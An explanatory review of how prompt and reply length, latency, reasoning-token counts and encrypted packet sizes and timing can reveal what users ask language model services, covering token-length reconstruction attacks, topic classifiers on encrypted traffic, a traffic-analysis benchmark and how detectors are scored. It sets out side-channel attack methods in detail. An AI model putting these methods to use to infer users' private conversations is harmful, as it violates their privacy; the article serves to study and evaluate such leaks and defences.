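# Output length, latency and compute usage as signals of language model misuse

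## What a language model request reveals besides its text

When a language model service such as ChatGPT answers a prompt, the exchange also produces metadata, which is information about the request other than its text. This includes the length of the prompt and reply, the amount of computation used, the user's waiting time, the account that made the request, and the size of the encrypted packets that carried the reply. Companies that run models search this metadata for signs of misuse, such as an account whose usage jumps overnight. Eavesdroppers can use the size and timing of the packets to guess the topic of an encrypted conversation.

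Output length, latency and compute usage do not show the purpose of a request. A very long reply might be malicious code or a translated novel. How useful each measurement is as evidence depends on who can see it and what else produces the same value, so it helps to follow one request through the system first.

### From the prompt to the last token

Language models read and write text as tokens, each a word or part of one. For example, a model may split "tokenize" into two tokens, "token" and "ize" (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024, *What Was Your Prompt?*). A space usually belongs to the same token as the word after it, and commas and full stops usually get tokens of their own. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) cites earlier work in which some languages needed up to 13 times as many tokens as English for the same content, because the models' vocabularies come mostly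 from English text. A high token count can therefore be due to the user's language alone.

The input token count is available first. It covers the user's message and whatever the application sends with it, such as instructions, documents or earlier turns of the conversation. The model then processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces one output token, a stage called prefill. It produces the remaining tokens one at a time in a second stage, called decode.

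Time to first token is the delay between sending the request and receiving the first piece of the reply. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026), a paper on timing leaks in shared model servers, attributes this delay mostly to queueing and prefill (processing the prompt), so it rises with server load and prompt length. The delay falls when the server has recently processed a prompt with the same opening, because many services cache the intermediate results and skip that part of the work. A long prompt that is mostly cached can therefore produce the same delay as a short one.

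For most replies the decode stage takes up the bulk of the time. The model picks each token by calculating probabilities for the next one, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. It cannot calculate the fifth token until the fourth exists, so a reply of *n* tokens takes *n* rounds. Microsoft's documentation compares this to a programming loop with one pass per token. Zhang and colleagues note that each round costs slightly more as the reply grows, but the time per token stays roughly constant, and generation time ends up close to proportional to the number of output tokens. For a reply of *N* tokens, Yan and Zhang write the total as:

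total time = time to first token + sum of the gaps before tokens 2 to *N*

Microsoft gives its Azure OpenAI customers a simpler formula for response time, which multiplies the average gap between tokens by the number of tokens instead of adding up every gap. If the first token takes half a second and each later one takes 20 milliseconds, a 100-token reply takes about 2.5 seconds and a 1,000-token reply about 20.5. OpenAI's *Latency optimization* guide gives developers a similar rule of thumb, that halving the output may cut the waiting time by about half.

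In practice, response time is a noisy measure of the token count, useful mainly to someone who cannot read the count itself. A busy server lengthens the gaps between tokens. Some services also use speculative decoding, which produces easily predicted tokens faster than hard ones. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) lists it among the causes of timing that varies with the content.

Many current models generate reasoning tokens, which the user does not see, before they answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem, and the company bills them as output. An answer in the OpenAI developer forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted* gives the example of 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token reply, which are billed as about 3,300 output tokens.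 At 20 milliseconds each, the 3,000 reasoning tokens would delay the visible reply by a minute. On these models, the wait for the first visible word can thus depend far more on the number of reasoning tokens than on the length of the prompt.

The number of reasoning tokens is only a rough measure of difficulty because it also depends on the developer's settings. Developers can choose an effort level, on some models from "none" up to "max", and the same question can produce very different counts at two levels. Within a level, the model still uses fewer tokens on simpler tasks. A request can also hit its token limit during the reasoning, in which case the customer pays but receives no visible text, and an analyst who measured the request by the length of the reply would record zero.

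When the model finishes, the provider creates a usage record that lists the number of input tokens, how many of those came from the cache, the number of output tokens, and how many of those were reasoning tokens. OpenAI returns this record to the customer with the reply. The output count includes all the tokens the model generated, so it is a fair measure of the text's length only for models that do no hidden reasoning.

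### What encryption hides and what it leaves

Most chat products stream replies, sending each piece as the model generates it, so the user doesn't spend 20 seconds looking at a blank screen. TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web traffic, protects each piece as it crosses the internet. The user's device and the server agree on a secret key and encrypt everything they send afterwards, so anyone who copies the traffic in transit gets bytes that look random.

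The number of bytes is another matter. The ciphers in common use with TLS today combine the text with an equally long run of pseudo-random bytes, which leaves its length as it was. McDonald and Bar Or summarise the result in one line:

size of ciphertext = size of plaintext + *C*

Here *C* is a small constant. *RFC 9846* (Rescorla, 2026), the current specification of TLS 1.3, gives the exact visible length of an encrypted record, the unit in which TLS packages data. This length is the sum of the content, any padding, one byte for the content type, and whatever the cipher adds. Padding is optional, meaningless data that a sender adds to hide the content's true length.

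Two things can make the formula less exact. Ciphers that work in fixed blocks round each message up, for instance to a multiple of 16 bytes, which obscures small differences in length. If text is compressed before encryption, the number of bytes also no longer follows directly from the number of characters, an exception Microsoft notes in its account of the problem. Weiss and colleagues found in 2024 that the vendors whose traffic they observed neither padded nor compressed it. Several providers have since begun adding random filler to their streams.

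Rescorla states that TLS is open to analysis of the length and timing of packets, so this exposure is not a flaw in the cipher. The specification provides padding but lets applications decide when and how much to pad. Rescorla warns that robust defences will probably slow delivery and increase traffic.

When a service streams a reply token by token, the sizes of the encrypted messages can reveal the length of each token. Suppose a model answers "The train leaves at noon" in five tokens, one per word, with any leading space included. The reply's token-length sequence, which lists the number of characters in each token in order, is 3, 6, 7, 3, 5. If the service sends each token separately, and the message format and encryption together add 100 bytes, the encrypted messages measure 103, 106, 107, 103 and 105 bytes. Anyone who knows the constant can subtract it to recover the sequence. Some of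 the services that Weiss and colleagues examined resent the whole reply so far with each new token. The sizes would then be 103, 109, 116, 119 and 124 bytes, and the increases from one message to the next would give the same lengths.

The sequence alone does not identify the sentence, since "The nurse smiled at Anna" has the same five lengths. Weiss and colleagues counted at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns that could fill two blanks in one short sentence, giving nearly 800,000 grammatical possibilities. But their experiments also showed that a trained model can often use context to pick the right one.

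Much of this depends on the service sending one token at a time. If it waits and sends the reply in one go, the five lengths collapse into a single total of 24 characters plus overhead. Zhang and colleagues study that harder case too, in which an eavesdropper has only the total encrypted size of the prompt, the total size of the reply and the response time. Batching, which means sending several tokens together, falls somewhere in between. (Researchers tend to say "packet size" for all of this. McDonald and Bar Or in fact took their sizes from the TLS records, since a long record can span several packets.)

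### Who sees which signal

**The provider** has exact counts for every request and can compare accounts. It also has the text, at least briefly, because it has to decrypt the prompt before the model can process it, but it may not keep it. OpenAI's guide mentions a Zero Data Retention arrangement for organisations, and under such terms an investigator who arrives a week later may have little besides the counts. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of use, writes that monitoring individual queries directly affects users' privacy, unlike monitoring a training run.

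**A cloud customer** is a person or company that uses somebody else's model through an account. It sees only its own usage. According to OpenAI's *Reviewing API usage and costs*, customers can sort their activity by project, user, model and API key (the password-like string a program uses to identify itself), going back one calendar year. They can also time their own requests. Customers normally know the text as well, because their own software sent it. But if someone steals a key, the thief's prompts never pass through the customer's software, so the customer's evidence is a usage log with unfamiliar numbers in it.

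**The network observer** can record encrypted packets but cannot read or change them. McDonald and Bar Or's examples are an internet service provider, a government agency and someone on the same café Wi-Fi. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, represent everything such an observer has as a list of each packet's time, size and direction. They note that this list reflects both the model, which affects how the reply streams, and the kind of prompt, which affects how much the model generates and for how long. Their tests therefore fixed the prompt when identifying the model and fixed the model when identifying the kind of prompt, which a real eavesdropper cannot do.

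Real observers usually also see network addresses, which Pouryousef and colleagues deliberately left out. An address often reveals which company runs the server, but little about who or what is using it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved AI programs on office computers, notes that an approved application and an unapproved script look identical from the network if both call the same provider. A model that runs on the user's own machine produces no outside traffic.

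| Signal | Provider | Cloud customer, for its own account | Network observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of prompt and reply | Usually | Yes, if its own software sent the request | No |
| Input tokens | Exact count | Exact count | Rough guess from the size of the upload |
| Reasoning tokens | Exact count | Exact count, where the provider reports it | No count; at most a longer wait |
| Output tokens | Exact count | Exact count | Estimate from packets or total time |
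| Time to first token | Yes | Yes, if it times its requests | Approximate |
| Delay between tokens | Yes | Yes, with streaming | Approximate, with streaming |
| Total time | Yes | Yes, if it times its requests | Yes |
| Packet sizes | Yes, but has better data | Yes, but has better data | Yes |
| Account, project, API key | Yes | Its own | No, only network addresses |

A side channel is an unintended source of information, such as size or timing, that reveals something about protected content. Packet sizes are a side channel in the strict sense when a network observer measures them, because the encryption was meant to keep such observers from reading the text. A provider that searches its own usage records is not exploiting a side channel, because it creates those records deliberately for billing and in most cases could read the text anyway.

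Padding can hide packet patterns from an eavesdropper without changing the provider's usage record. Evidence that packet patterns reveal a conversation's topic lends little support to the idea that token counts reveal misuse. A pattern of several hundred sizes and delays holds much more information than the few totals in a usage record, and knowing the topic doesn't establish the user's intention. A provider could in principle log the finer timing too, but a study would still have to show that it helps detect misuse specifically.

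Customers can exploit side channels too. The attacker in Yan and Zhang's paper is an ordinary API user who times only their own requests to learn whether another customer's prompt is in a shared cache.

### How researchers score a detector

Anyone who uses metadata to look for something ends up sorting requests into those that raise an alert and those that do not. Take an invented test with 1,000 requests, 100 of them misuse:

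| | Misuse | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| No alert | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, in this test 80 of 125, or 64%. Recall is the share of misuse cases that raise an alert, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alert, 45 of 900, or 5%. The share of alerts that are wrong is much higher, 45 of 125, or 36%, and it rises steeply when misuse is rarer than one request in ten.

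Plain accuracy is less informative. The detector in the table classifies 93.5% of requests correctly, but a detector that never raised an alert would get 90% right. Pouryousef and colleagues instead use balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each class. The detector in the table has a recall of 80% for misuse and 95% for harmless requests, so its balanced accuracy is 87.5%. A detector that never raised an alert would score 50%.

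Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent users. AUROC, the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random true case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is convenient for comparing studies because it doesn't depend on the proportion of misuse in the test. For the same reason, it can overstate how useful a detector is in practice, since even one with an excellent AUROC can overwhelm its operators with false alarms when true cases are very rare.

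AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, depends on how common true cases are in the test. A detector that guesses scores about the same as their share, which would be 10% for the table above. McDonald and Bar Or chose this measure because an eavesdropper with limited resources cares most about avoiding false alarms. They describe 50% as the score of a random classifier, which is right only when half the cases are true. Their full set for one model had 10,000 queries on the target topic and 11,716 on other subjects, so guessing would score about 46%, close to their figure. In a test where one request in a thousand was misuse, guessing would score 0.1%. An AUPRC of 40% would therefore be worse than guessing on their set but far better than guessing on the test with rare misuse.

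## Experiments that rebuild replies from encrypted token lengths

In February 2024, Weiss and three colleagues at Ben-Gurion University warned several AI companies that an eavesdropper could work out much of what their chatbots wrote, despite the encryption. They presented the work that August at the USENIX Security conference. It was the first public attack to rebuild replies from token-length sequences.

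The researchers examined 15 services and found that ten exposed token lengths: ChatGPT, OpenAI's marketplace of custom chatbots, OpenAI's API (which lets other companies' software use its models), Microsoft Copilot, Anthropic's Claude, and writing tools from Writesonic, Notion, ClickUp, TextCortex and CKSource. They listed Poe, Perplexity and CopyAI as possibly exposed, and found no exposure at Google's Bard or GitHub Copilot. An earlier version of the paper also named Workers AI, a service from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Cloudflare changed its streams after the warning and said that, as far as it could assess, its customers faced no outstanding risk.

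### From lengths to sentences

Weiss and colleagues treated the task as translating a list of token lengths into English. A one-character token is almost certainly punctuation, since even "a" counts as two characters with its leading space. They used these tokens to divide each reply into segments of roughly a sentence.

Many sentences can share the same token lengths, so the attack sometimes picked the wrong one. In one test, ChatGPT wrote that alcohol can have a harmful effect on "liver function", and the attack returned the same sentence ending in "sleep patterns". Both endings consist of a six-character token and a nine-character token, counting the space before each word, so the attack has to choose between them based on what an assistant is likely to write.

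To supply that knowledge, the researchers trained two copies of T5, an existing language model that could already translate, on length sequences paired with the original text. One copy reconstructed the first segment of a reply. The other reconstructed each later segment and also received the text generated for the previous one, because a sentence about applying itch cream is probably followed by another about itch cream. Each copy generated several candidates, and the researchers kept the one to which it assigned the highest probability.

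Weiss and colleagues took their text from UltraChat, a public collection of 1.5 million conversations generated with GPT-4 Turbo. They used the first reply from each of the 570,000 conversations that began with a general question. They set aside 10,000 replies for tuning and 10,000 for the final test, and removed test questions that closely resembled training questions. Training took about 12 days on one graphics card, so the attack did not require a government agency's resources.

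The same general approach works on signals other than network traffic. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) rebuilt text from processor cache activity on computers that ran models locally, though that attack requires a program on the victim's machine.

### What "reconstructed" means

Weiss and colleagues write in their paper's abstract that they accurately reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 53%. Both figures refer to the first segment of each reply, and a guess did not have to match word for word to count.

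The main score was cosine similarity. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the score measures how similar two lists are, from −1 to 1. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it scored over 0.5. They chose this threshold after showing 50 pairs of original and guessed sentences to 100 people recruited online and asking whether the guess revealed the content or topic of the original "in any way". Most people said yes when the similarity was above about 0.5.

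That is a lenient standard. One guess that scored 0.53 turned foods that help with "mental focus and productivity" into foods that help with "weight loss and inflammation". An eavesdropper would learn that the user had asked about diet and would be wrong about why. (The guess doesn't even fit the lengths exactly, since "focus" is a letter longer than "loss". The model sometimes bent the lengths to produce a sensible sentence.)

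The 27% figure uses a much stricter threshold of 0.9. At that level the errors are mostly small. In a sentence about the legal side of divorce, a guess that scored 0.92 had "potential" where the original had "important" and "someone" where it had "couples". An eavesdropper reading that guess would have missed almost nothing.

The success rate fell as the researchers scored more of each reply:

| Part of the reply scored | Similarity above 0.5 | Similarity above 0.9 | Identical, character for character |
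|---|---|---|---|
| First segment | 53% | 27% | 13% |
| First two segments | 45% | 20% | 7% |
| First five segments | 39% | 14% | 3% |
| First ten segments | 38% | 11% | 1% |
| Whole reply | 38% | 9% | 1% |

The attack recovered the general subject of a whole reply more than a third of the time, and the exact text about 1% of the time. Replies averaged more than 12 segments, and one wrong word rules out an exact match. Openings were easier to reconstruct than later segments because they contain more of the assistant's stock phrases. A good opening also helped with the rest of the reply, and the researchers found that the attack on the whole reply would succeed when the first segment scored above 0.6.

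Some publicity missed these distinctions. SoS-VO's *Hackers Can Read Private AI-Assistant Chats Even Though They're Encrypted*, a security research site's summary of a news report, gave 29% as the share of responses inferred with "perfect word accuracy". That figure matches the share "accurately" reconstructed in the March 2024 version of the paper, which gave 29% and 55% where the final version gives 27% and 53%. The final paper's share of exact matches is less than half of 29%, even for first segments.

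### Why it worked, and where it worked less well

Most of the success came from training on the target assistant's own replies. The model built by Weiss and colleagues had a success rate of 53% on first segments when trained on GPT-4's replies, but only 5% when trained on C4, a general collection of text. GPT-4 itself scored 0.07% when given the lengths as a puzzle with a worked example.

Assistants of that period were very repetitive. They opened with disclaimers such as "As an AI language model" or templates such as "Certainly! Here's a simple and classic recipe for". Numbered lists produced a recognisable run of short tokens. Some names and phrases, including "Yellowstone National Park", had such unusual sequences of token lengths that the reconstruction model often got them exactly right whatever the context. It also correctly rebuilt a sentence about the Greek economic crisis and small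 businesses in Athens, a subject absent from its training data.

Refusals are the pattern most relevant to misuse. Weiss and colleagues point out that assistants nearly always decline harmful requests in a set form and name what they are declining, such as help with phishing. An observer who recognised such a refusal would learn something about the request as well as the reply. But the dataset contained no such refusals, so the suggestion remains untested. A refusal would also show only that the assistant considered the request off limits, and assistants refuse plenty of innocent questions.

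The attack's success rate fell from 53% to 28% on unfamiliar topics. To test this, the researchers showed GPT-4 Turbo a sample of UltraChat, had it write questions on other topics, and collected its answers. The lower figure is probably a better guide to how well the attack would work against a stranger, but it may still be optimistic, since a model wrote the questions and real users ask odder things. The study also covered only English. The attack recovers the reply but not the prompt, which usually travels as a single encrypted message, so an eavesdropper has to infer the question from the answer.

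The remaining condition was technical. The attack did best when each message added exactly one token, and services differed in how closely they kept to this. Weiss and colleagues tested four of them, again on first segments:

| Service | Success without buffering | Success with buffering |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI marketplace chatbots | 53% | 50% |
| Microsoft Copilot, in browser | 41% | 30% |
| ChatGPT, in browser | 38% | 36% |
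| OpenAI API | 18% | 18% |

Buffering here means sending some tokens in batches, so that two tokens look like one long one. These services did this by day but not at night. The API sent tokens in pairs at all hours, and the attack's success rate against it was less than half the rate against ChatGPT. Copilot added data of varying length to the start of its replies, which hid the lengths of the first two tokens. The gap between how often the attack inferred the topic and how often it recovered the exact wording was especially wide for Copilot. Exact matches made up about 0.5% of first segments without buffering, and there were none with it.

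Weiss and colleagues took the Copilot result as evidence that the attack transfers between assistants, since the only assistant replies in their training data came from GPT-4. This evidence is thin because their own table of services lists Copilot as running on GPT-4, so the two products shared an underlying model. The test doesn't show how well the attack would have worked against an assistant with a different model, such as Claude, without new training data.

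These figures describe services as they were in early 2024. Most of the companies changed their systems within a month of the warning, but Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic had not answered after six weeks of messages. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 Cloudflare padded all its traffic, OpenAI and others padded their web chats, and APIs packed several tokens into each packet, which made the 2024 method ineffective there. Assistants' phrasing has also changed, so the old success rates may not apply even to a service that still streams one token at a time.

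### Private attributes and a formal definition

A year after the first warnings, Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) approached the problem from cryptographic theory. In *Wiretapping LLMs*, they used what they call an indistinguishability framework to define what it means for a streaming service to be secure against a network observer.

Indistinguishability is the usual way to define secure encryption. In the textbook version, an adversary chooses two messages, receives the encrypted form of one picked at random, and guesses which it is. Pure guessing is right half the time, so the adversary's advantage is

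advantage = |probability of a correct guess − 1/2|

The encryption is secure if no adversary with realistic computing power can get an advantage noticeably above zero. Textbook definitions normally require the two messages to have the same length, because ordinary encryption does not hide length and an adversary could otherwise use it to win the game easily.

Streaming gets around that restriction. "The train leaves at noon" and "Your results look normal" both have 24 characters, so an observer sees the same size if a service sends either one whole. If the service streams them word by word, the lengths are 3, 6, 7, 3 and 5 for the first and 4, 8, 5 and 7 for the second, counting the space before each word, and the observer can tell them apart every time. The service can therefore fail the test even if its cipher is flawless. Soleimani and colleagues presented an attack to show that real services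 with streaming APIs are insecure under their framework.

The attack extracts token sizes from the encrypted packets, as in the 2024 work. It also detects whether the server used certain optimisations to produce a token, such as speculative decoding, which tends to deliver predictable text in bursts. Weiss and colleagues did not use these bursts.

Soleimani and colleagues used these signals to predict private attributes in medical and financial applications. They were right 71–92% of the time on a service running vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, and 50–90% of the time on ChatGPT. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Weiss and colleagues, because predicting an attribute means choosing among known options rather than rebuilding a reply from an almost unlimited range of possible text. *NetEcho* classes the study among those that recover the topic of a conversation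 but not its wording.

The ranges are also hard to interpret without knowing how many values each attribute could take. With equally common values, 50% accuracy is no better than chance if there are two values, but five times the chance rate if there are ten. The top of the ChatGPT range, 90%, would be strong evidence of a leak in either case, unless one value was so common that always guessing it would score nearly as well. Pouryousef and colleagues complain more broadly that studies in this field each use their own data, labels and assumptions about the eavesdropper, so the attacks can't be ranked by their published scores.

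## Experiments that classify topics and tasks from traffic patterns

An eavesdropper can identify a conversation's topic more easily than its wording. In *Whisper Leak*, published in November 2025, McDonald and Bar Or, both of Microsoft, trained classifiers to pick out conversations on one chosen topic from the sizes and timing of encrypted records. They did not try to recover sentences, so their method can still work when a service sends several tokens together. In Microsoft's announcement, they name protest, banned material, elections and journalism as topics an oppressive government might look for.

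### One topic among thousands of questions

McDonald and Bar Or chose the legality of money laundering as their test topic. They had a language model write 100 versions of the question, from "What is the legal status of money laundering?" to "Is it a no-no to launder money?", and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models. They also sent each model 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, once each. They added extra spaces at random points to make every prompt unique, so that a provider's cache would not distort the timing of the repeats.

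The researchers then trained three kinds of classifier on the recordings. LightGBM builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory of it. BERT is a language model already trained on ordinary text. To use it, the researchers sorted the sizes and delays into 50 ranges each and gave every range its own token, so the model could read a recording as if it were a sentence. They kept 20 of the 100 phrasings for testing, repeated the exercise five times with different splits, and reported the median.

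The best classifier's AUPRC ranged from 71.2% for one of Amazon's models to 100% (after rounding) for one of Mistral's. Guessing would score about 46%. The researchers write that 17 of the 28 models exceed 98%, but in their results table only 12 do, with a 13th at exactly 98.0%. Seventeen exceed 97%. These seven models show the spread:

| Model | Best score | Best with sizes only | Best with timing only |
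|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 100.0% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek R1, on Microsoft's service | 99.9% | 99.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, on OpenAI's service | 98.6% | 98.6% | 76.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.2% | 80.1% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, on Microsoft's service | 91.0% | 91.0% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 78.5% | 83.4% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 71.2% | 70.5% | 67.7% |

Sizes alone gave a better score than timing alone for 24 of the 28 models, and timing alone never passed 85.4%. Across all models, the LSTM averaged 89% with sizes and 71% with timing. (The paper gives 97.1% as the average for sizes, which is close to the median of that column, not its mean.) The four exceptions were three of Google's Gemini models and Microsoft's Phi-3.5. The Gemini models sent an estimated 18 to 56 tokens in each message, which obscures the lengths of individual tokens but preserves some of the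 timing pattern. This can't explain all four exceptions, because Phi-3.5 sent one token at a time. For Claude 3 Haiku, neither signal alone scored much above 80%, but the two together reached 91%.

Nearly half the conversations in this test were about money laundering, which is nothing like a real network. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a setting with 10,000 other conversations for every one on the topic. The projection needs only the recall and the false positive rate:

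precision = recall / (recall + 10,000 × false positive rate)

At a threshold that caught 5% of the target conversations (5% recall), the projected precision was 100% for 20 models. It was still 100% for 17 models at 20% recall and for eight models at 50% recall. For the eight most resistant models, it was under 3% even at 5% recall.

Precision of 100% here means that no harmless question in the test set scored above the threshold. For OpenAI's o1-mini and three other models, precision drops from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall. The formula gives 10.5% when there is one false alarm among 2,343 harmless questions, a fifth of the Quora set, so a single question seems to account for the drop. A test this small can't show whether the true false positive rate is zero or one in 5,000, and at one in 5,000 there would be two false alarms for every target conversation on the network. McDonald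 and Bar Or advise reading the projections conservatively.

The target was also very narrow. The list contains both "Is money laundering a crime?" and "Just out of curiosity, is money laundering a crime?", so a phrasing in the test set could easily have a near-duplicate in the training set. An assistant presumably gives much the same answer to both, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise that answer and little else about financial crime. The researchers have not yet tried a wider set of related questions. A random sample from Quora would also include few questions on similar subjects such as tax evasion, which a classifier would be most likely to confuse with the target.

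The experiment is even weaker evidence about misuse, because the people who ask whether money laundering is illegal include law students and bank staff, and people who launder money probably already know that it is.

McDonald and Bar Or call their results a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because more training data, longer conversations and repeated observation of one user could all help. Their experiment with 121,111 recordings of GPT-4o gives some support to the point about data, since all three kinds of classifier kept improving as the training set grew. But they also note that varied traffic and network noise could make the attack less effective, so "lower bound" seems too strong a description of what a real eavesdropper could achieve. Several providers changed their streams after private warnings that began in June 2025, and all the figures above predate those changes.

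### A benchmark with ten models and six kinds of prompt

In September 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues released a public dataset for measuring several kinds of leak. They sent 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories, to each of ten models in 100 separate sessions, producing 60,000 traffic recordings. The models were small open-weight ones, with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, running on the researchers' own server, although the paper's title refers to cloud services. The researchers also recorded the traffic on that server, so the recordings lack most of the delays and losses of a real network.

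The researchers used a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote on the answer. They reduced each recording to 168 statistics, such as the average packet size or the longest pause, and gave the classifier those instead of the packet sequence. For the main tests, they put all recordings of a given prompt in either the training set or the test set, so the classifier was tested only on prompts that were not in its training data.

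| Target | Options | Chance | Accuracy in the detailed results | Accuracy in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model replied | 10 | 10% | 95.7% | 97.7% |
| Category of prompt | 6 | 16.7% | 65.1% with all traffic, 67.4% with the reply only | 76.7% |
| Task of a team of agents | 10 | 10% | 85.3% or 86.0%, depending on how the team is organised | Up to 90.7% |

The higher figures in the abstract don't appear in any of the paper's tables. Pouryousef and colleagues don't explain which experiment produced the 76.7% for prompt category, or why it is about ten points above their main results. It may come from an easier test, such as one where the same prompts appeared in training, or from an earlier version of the data. The second explanation is plausible because the abstract reports 2,838 multi-agent runs, while the description of the method reports 3,970. The 65–67% figures are safer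 to use because the paper describes how the researchers obtained them.

The classifier identified prompt category slightly better from the reply alone than from the whole exchange. Prompt length differed greatly between categories, with a median encrypted size of 1,388 bytes in one and 77.5 bytes in another, and the classifier reached 51.7% accuracy from the request alone. Pouryousef and colleagues call relying on prompt length a shortcut, since a user can lengthen a prompt without changing what it asks for, and they treat the reply-only test as more demanding. Adding the request features may have lowered accuracy because the classifier learned the lengths of particular training prompts, which new prompts did not share.

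The reply's timing alone gave 55.4% accuracy, its packet sizes alone 49.1%, and its total volume alone 37.1%. Total volume is the closest measure a network observer has to an output token count. Its accuracy was more than twice the chance rate, so length carries some information about the kind of request. But when the researchers removed the volume features, accuracy fell by only 0.05 percentage points, so volume added almost nothing to the finer measurements.

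Accuracy also varied widely between models. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of the ten, and the standard deviation of reply-only accuracy was 11 points.

### The adversarial requests

Pouryousef and colleagues call one of the six categories adversarial requests. This is the nearest public test of whether an observer could spot misuse from encrypted traffic alone. Their results by category use only the labels C1 to C6, but they identify C2 as code generation and C3 as mathematical reasoning, which matches the order in which they list the categories. Adversarial requests come last in that list, so they are C6. The long prompts in C1 also fit this order, because summarisation comes first and a request for a summary normally includes the text to summarise.

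| Category | Precision | Recall | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, summarisation | 75.7% | 79.9% | Logical reasoning |
| C2, code generation | 58.3% | 52.8% | Mathematical reasoning |
| C3, mathematical reasoning | 66.7% | 67.1% | Code generation |
| C4, logical reasoning | 69.1% | 73.2% | Adversarial requests |
| C5, technical explanation | 66.1% | 59.6% | Adversarial requests |
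| C6, adversarial requests | 66.4% | 71.2% | Logical reasoning |

The classifiers caught 71.2% of the adversarial requests, and 66.4% of the recordings they labelled adversarial were adversarial. Both figures are far above chance but in the middle of the range for the request types tested, so they are not evidence that adversarial requests have an unusually distinctive pattern. The classifiers were better at recognising requests for a summary. They also labelled 12% of the technical explanations and 9% of the logic questions as adversarial.

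The full dataset has 10,000 adversarial recordings and 50,000 others. The reported precision and recall imply about 7,100 correct alerts and 3,600 false ones, a false positive rate of about 7%. One recording in six was adversarial, a far higher share than would be expected in any ordinary service's traffic.

The more basic problem is that all 10,000 recordings come from ten prompts. Repeating a prompt 100 times on each of ten models shows how much the traffic varies for that prompt, but not what the traffic looks like for other adversarial requests. The classifiers faced an average of two new prompts in each of the five rounds of testing, so a different set of ten could give quite different results.

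Pouryousef and colleagues also don't print the ten prompts or define "adversarial", which could mean requests for dangerous information, attempts to get around a model's safety training, or both. The median encrypted size was 95.5 bytes, so most of the prompts were probably about one sentence long, unlike the long role-playing scripts that people often use to get around safety training.

The published results don't separate refusals from compliant answers, so it is unclear what the classifiers learned. If the models mostly refused, the classifiers may have learned to recognise a short stock refusal, which Weiss and colleagues suggested in 2024 that an eavesdropper could look for. Such a detector would flag the attempts that failed and miss the ones that worked. If the models mostly complied, the classifiers would have picked up something about the harmful answers themselves, which would be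 a more interesting result.

A stricter test would compare harmful prompts with harmless ones that closely resemble them. *RouteScan* (2026) describes such a test, using harmless versions made by replacing only the harmful expressions in each prompt. It reports an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.892. But the signal was the workload of different parts of the model on the graphics card, which is visible to a provider but not to a network observer.

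### Why bursts matter more than volume

A burst is a run of packets in one direction with no packet in the other direction in between. A streamed reply typically contains many bursts, each with a size, a duration and a gap before the next. Two replies with the same total size can therefore have very different bursts.

Pouryousef and colleagues found that a classifier using only burst features identified the model with 94.2% accuracy, almost as well as one using all 168 features. With only total volume and direction, accuracy was 30.2%. Removing the burst features from the full set lowered accuracy by more than nine points, while removing any other group made no difference or improved it slightly.

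A classifier's accuracy depends partly on the choice of classifier, so the researchers also estimated the leak directly as mutual information:

information gained = uncertainty about the model before − uncertainty after seeing the traffic

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. With ten equally likely models, the initial uncertainty is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The sizes of the bursts in the reply alone removed 3.02 bits, leaving 0.30, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among 1.2 equally likely models. The delays between packets alone removed 1.68 bits, and the rate of transmission alone removed 1.25.

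Fano's inequality implies that with 0.30 bits of uncertainty left among ten models, no classifier could be right more than about 97% of the time. The random forest reached 86.9% with burst sizes alone and 23.1% with total response volume. The 3.02-bit figure is an estimate that assumes the features are independent once the model is known.

Much of this signal may have little to do with language. The size of the smallest burst in a reply barely varied for each model, and it took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that the serving software adds records whose size depends on the model. A message containing the model's name, for example, would do this. They therefore describe the result as a fingerprint of the whole deployed system. Different server software could change that fingerprint even if the model stayed the same.

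The 3.02-bit estimate also covers only which model replied. The researchers did not make the same estimate for prompt categories, where accuracy was much lower, so the figure does not show that bursts reveal nearly everything about a request.

### Agents at work

An agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a task and carry it out in steps, often with tools such as a search engine. Its traffic has more structure than a chat's because each step can involve a request, a wait and a reply of a characteristic size.

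Pouryousef and colleagues recorded teams of two to five agents at work on ten kinds of task, including bargaining, bug fixing, contract analysis and clinical reasoning. All the agents used the same small model, so the classifier could not rely on differences between models to identify the task. It used only the traffic between the agents and the model, not the messages among the agents. It identified the kind of task with 85.3% balanced accuracy when all the agents could message one another, and 86.0% when a central planner relayed their messages.

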